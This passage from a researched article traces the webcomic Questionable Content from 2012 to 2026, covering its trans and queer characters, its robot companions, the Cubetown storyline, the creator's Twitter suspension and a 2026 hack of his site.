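Jacques complained to Patreon and posted its answer on Twitter. Patreon told him that it had not made the decision lightly and believed it was best for creators in the long run, and it encouraged him to educate his fans about it (Tubefilter, 2017). He summed this up as "you're gonna lose patrons but whatever, it will probably be fine".

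A week after the announcement, Patreon dropped the plan. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, apologised in a letter that Gizmodo's *Patreon to World* printed in full. He conceded that the new system would have hit patrons who gave $1 to $2 hardest, and that Patreon had underestimated how much people valued having their pledges billed together. According to Slashdot, Jacques had earlier quoted Conte as admitting, in coarser language, that the company had botched the rollout.

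Conte could not bring back the patrons who had left. Jacques was less exposed than artists who relied on Patreon alone, since merchandise and advertising had recently made up two thirds of his profits. He stayed on Patreon. In September 2026, QC's home page had two links to his Patreon and one to his merchandise at TopatoCo above the day's strip. A link for one-off donations through PayPal was further down.

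## A wider cast, more robots and the strip today, 2012 to 2026

Jacques introduced Claire Augustus in strip 2203, around June 2012, as an intern at the college library where Marten worked. In strip 2323, late that year, she told Marten she was a trans woman. They became a couple in strip 2807, in the autumn of 2014, and have stayed together. Marten's earlier love interests were Faye and Dora. After he settled down with Claire, fewer of the stories were about him.

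Jacques told Cook in late 2014 that he had done quite a bit of research for Claire, though much of it was thinking about what it meant for a straight white man to write a trans character. "I didn't want to screw it up!" he said. Cook, a trans woman herself, had noticed that nobody in the comic reacted badly or asked Claire anything rude. Jacques explained that Marten was laid-back, and that he had reacted similarly to trans people he met at college, before he really understood what being trans was. But most of the characters did not yet know Claire was trans, and he thought some of them might ask inappropriate questions. He wanted trans readers to feel safe in the comic, so he expected he would have to write those scenes very carefully.

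Jacques had not planned the romance between Claire and Marten. Cook recalled that he had once meant to introduce a trans character much earlier, but he told her he'd had no love story in mind for one. As he usually did, he worked out the story while writing it, and the more he wrote the two together, "the cuter it got".

### Zoe Tunnell's rereading

In York Vision's *20 Questions with Jeph Jacques*, an interview from about 2013, Jacques said that the comic's title was a bit of a joke because it had little questionable content. But in Women Write About Comics' *Questionable Content’s 17-year Journey From Edgy Shocks to Queer Comfort Food* (2020), Zoe Tunnell, who had read QC for most of her adult life, called roughly the first 500 strips painful to get through, with jokes about rape and assault and hardly a likeable character. She also criticized "The Talk", which Cook had recommended as a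 starting point. She found Faye's monologue clunky and thought Jacques could not yet draw well enough to carry the emotion. Still, she took the story as an early sign that he wanted to do more than shock people.

Tunnell traced the improvement through particular strips. In strip 974, from 2007, Tai talks about a time when she presented as male, and Marten worries that he has been using the wrong pronouns. Tunnell was surprised to find that conversation in a comic from that time. Jacques kept making transphobic jokes for a while afterwards, which Tunnell attributed to ignorance rather than malice.

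A bigger change came with Marten and Dora's break-up, around strip 1797. Tunnell thought that a thousand strips earlier Jacques would have played it for as much drama as possible. Instead, Faye is furious with Dora but helps her find a therapist, and the friends stay friends. When Tai later wants to go out with Dora, Marten accepts that he has no right to object. (Tai and Dora have since married.)

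Claire mattered to Tunnell as one of the first wholly positive trans characters in anything she followed. Seeing the other characters accept Claire helped Tunnell notice the transphobia she had absorbed, and by the time she wrote the essay she had been out as a trans woman for almost a year. She still criticized Claire's coming-out speech as the kind writers often give trans characters, and she found Jacques's efforts to make Claire a good example sometimes cloying. Readers had also complained that he glossed over what trans people go through. He later had Claire acknowledge that outside her circle of friends there were bigots who hated her for existing.

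That complaint was probably hard to avoid, given what Jacques had told Cook he wanted. If nobody is ever cruel to Claire, trans readers can relax, but the comic leaves out part of their lives.

Kogel had compared the QC of 2005, 2008 and 2012 and seen three different comics. Tunnell, who had also read the strips in between, saw Jacques correcting himself. She is a fan, but her account is easier to check than most because she gives the strip numbers.

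### Faye and Bubbles

Faye worked at Dora's coffee shop for most of the comic's first twelve years, and for a long time Jacques treated her drinking as a joke. In strip 2879, published in early 2015, Dora fired her after catching her drunk at work. Faye found a new job repairing robots damaged in an illegal fighting ring.

There she met Bubbles, who first appears in strip 3003 as the ring's bouncer. She is a very large, shy, burgundy former combat robot, traumatised by her time as a soldier. Their boss, a criminal robot named Corpse Witch, was holding Bubbles's memories hostage. Jacques took about two years to resolve this storyline, partly by bringing in immensely intelligent AIs who secretly watch over the others. Faye and Bubbles then opened a legal repair shop, Union Robotics.

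Faye and Bubbles became a couple in strip 3744, around May 2018, almost three years after Bubbles arrived. Faye's earlier partners had all been human men, and neither she nor Bubbles had been attracted to women before. When Faye talks it over with Marten in strip 3736, he suggests that Bubbles may be the exception.

In *My ship is full of Questionable Content*, published by Skiffy & Fanty when the comic had reached strip 3745, the reviewer was delighted that its romance and science fiction had come together after some fifteen years. The reviewer also asked why Jacques's AIs have genders at all, a question he had never settled. The reviewer could imagine a companion robot being designed with a gender, but saw no obvious use for one in a military robot.

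The same reviewer wanted the story on the ballot for the Hugo Awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction, but did not expect it to get there. Jacques had not set the romance apart as a chapter, and no single day's strip stood out, so voters had nothing convenient to nominate. New readers also had no obvious place to start, and the reviewer advised them to begin at strip 3001.

### What the robots are for

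In 2005 Jacques wrote under strip 399 that QC's world was "considerably stranger than our own" and that he was surprised how often people took the little talking robots for granted. He was partly to blame, since he preferred writing about people and was already giving Pintsize less to do.

In 2014 Jacques told Cook that the robots' "literal purpose" was to help out "their people", though he said they also liked making sarcastic remarks. This fits the AnthroPCs, such as Hannelore's Winslow and Marigold's Momo, each of whom began as one human's companion. Skiffy & Fanty's reviewer placed them somewhere between a phone, a best friend and a very clever pet. But Jacques's description was already too narrow, because in 2013, around strip 2492, he had written about May, an AI who was in prison as a human offender might be.

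Later robots have careers. Roko Basilisk, whose name plays on a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, is a police officer when she first appears in strip 3311. In strip 3837 she replays a recent conversation in which she had to explain that she was not the kind of cop who would hold a grudge. She is disturbed that she had to specify this, so she resigns on the spot and later becomes a social worker. Tunnell found the story compelling but pointed out that Jacques had told it through a robot, a member of a fictional minority, and left out the racial bias in real policing.

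The robots have as much trouble with their bodies as with their jobs. According to SF Encyclopedia, some AIs live in boxes like iPads with little arms and legs, while others have stylised robot bodies or closely human ones, mostly in pastel colours. They can change bodies if they can pay. Winslow begins as something like an iPod and later gets a humanoid body. Pintsize buys a human-sized body and realises that his friends will not accept his old pranks when he is in it. Another AI loses a body in an absurd accident and has great difficulty accepting the replacement.

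Green Man Review's *Jeph Jacques’ Questionable Content* lists this kind of distress, along with the characters' drinking and weed-smoking, among the things that make QC a slice-of-life comic, meaning one about everyday work, friendship and romance. A ComicsAlliance reader's guide makes much the same point, praising Jacques for giving his characters depression, jealousy and other human troubles even when they aren't human.

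Jacques brought the robots back to the centre of the comic, but his view of what was interesting hadn't changed. He now gave robots the same kinds of problems he enjoyed giving people.

The anthropologist Rebecca Gibson discussed QC in *Desire in the Age of Robots and AI* (2020), a study of robot companions, both those people imagine and those engineers can build. She thought Jacques kept conflict between humans and robots to a minimum and had his characters try hard to understand one another. His robots work to stay independent or to earn money for themselves. They can choose companionship and sex, and they can be as good or as unpleasant as any human. Gibson concluded that they are "by and large, treated well" but "not treated as complete equals". As evidence of the inequality, she cited, among other things, the stories in which a robot wants one body but can only afford another.

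Her account fits the coffee shop better than the fighting ring, where Bubbles was hardly free to leave a boss who had her memories. Skiffy & Fanty's reviewer had noted two years earlier that AnthroPCs are explicitly property, and that humans fear and oppress AIs in general. Some AIs do far better. Station, who runs an orbital facility, owns a small but very valuable share of the company that built him. The robots in QC are treated well largely because Jacques writes mostly about kind people, and the law in their world gives many robots little protection from anyone else.

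Gibson found many people of colour in the cast. Tunnell agreed that Jacques had added several, including Renee and Brun, but thought they often ended up in supporting roles, partly because Jacques was so fond of exploring the setting through androids. Jacques told Cook in 2014 that it would be fun to write more gay men, and by 2020 he was writing a romance between Claire's brother Clinton, who was questioning his sexuality, and Elliott, a gentle, very large man.

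### Cubetown

Around strip 5000, Jacques broke up the household he had started with. Claire had qualified as a librarian and was being considered for a job at Cubetown, a fictional research institute off the coast of Nova Scotia where humans and AIs work together. Moray X-21, the robot who interviewed her by video, is made of goo and can carry objects inside her body without damaging them. She is an extension of Cubetown's Director, according to Questionable Content Wiki's *Moray X-21*, and she met Claire and Marten at the airport and showed them round. Claire became the Librarian, in effect the institute's chief executive and deputy to the Director, an AI in the form of a blob of jelly.

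By strip 5002, in March 2023, Marten had moved there too. He had shared an apartment with Faye since the comic's first weeks, almost twenty years earlier in real time. He now runs a minimalist coffee shop called Mood Coffee, and his girlfriend works for an AI. Pintsize, the AI companion he lived with when the comic began, no longer lives with him.

Jacques had moved to Nova Scotia in 2015, about seven and a half years before his main character did. The character's move gave Jacques a new group of people to write about. He could also keep writing about the old group, since Dora still had her coffee shop and Faye and Bubbles still had their repair business.

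### "Elon Musk"

Jacques lost his Twitter account a few months before Marten's move. Elon Musk had bought the company in late October 2022 and quickly began changing verification, the check mark that showed an account belonged to the person it named. Verified users could edit their display names. Jacques, the comedian Kathy Griffin and many others changed theirs to "Elon Musk" and posted provocative and offensive remarks as him, according to McMaster University's *Impersonation and parody*.

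Musk announced on 6 November that Twitter would permanently suspend accounts for impersonation, as Bajak reported in *Musk expels comedian Kathy Griffin from Twitter for impersonating him* (2022). Twitter suspended both Griffin and Jacques. On 11 November, Canada's CBC Radio published an interview with Jacques about his ban.

As with walmart.horse, Jacques made a joke with a famous name, lost what he had used to make it, and got into the national news. But this time he lost something useful, a Twitter account where he had talked to readers for years, including about Patreon's fees. The comic itself was on his own website, which Musk did not control.

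### Strip 5000 and the Aurora final

Jacques published strip 5000, "Sunday(?) Best", on Friday 10 March 2023. The same year, QC was a finalist for the Aurora Award for Best Graphic Novel, one of Canada's prizes for science fiction and fantasy. In the 2000s, by contrast, other web cartoonists had voted it the outstanding romantic comic three times. QC became an Aurora finalist without the neat, separate chapters that Skiffy & Fanty's reviewer thought it would need for a Hugo nomination.

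### The hack, and a strip every weekday

In late April or early May 2026 someone hacked questionablecontent.net, and the site went down. This was potentially much worse for Jacques than the Twitter ban, because he relied on his own site to reach readers. He redirected the address to his personal site, jephjacques.com, and posted new strips there. By late June the old site was back online, but it still lacked the strips he had published in the meantime, about 40 if he kept to five a week. By 3 September strip 5909 was on its front page.

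He seems to have kept to his schedule throughout. *Negative Reinforcement*, strip 5915, was online by 11 September 2026, 915 weekdays after strip 5000. The latest strip, *Drinks And A Show*, is number 5971 and was online by Monday 30 November, 971 weekdays after strip 5000. That is one strip per weekday, or about 261 a year, with no gap for the hack or public holidays. The numbering can include guest strips, so he may have had a few days off.

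He had been nearly as regular before that. Between strip 178, in September 2004, and strip 5000, he published 4,822 strips in about 4,830 weekdays, so in eighteen and a half years he fell behind by two weeks at most.

Jacques usually adds a short caption under each strip, and in the autumn of 2026 several captions were about characters who were not in the original household. Under *Honest To A Fault*, strip 5943, he asked readers not to give Willow anxiety. A week later, under *Pivot Point*, he wrote that Anh's best "isn't very good though". In late November he named Claire's brother in the title of strip 5966, *Clinton Un-Blows It?*, and wrote in the caption that "he's doing his best". Two days later, under *In Her Clutches*, he sympathised with Brun. If he keeps publishing one strip every weekday, he will reach number 6000 on 8 January 2027.
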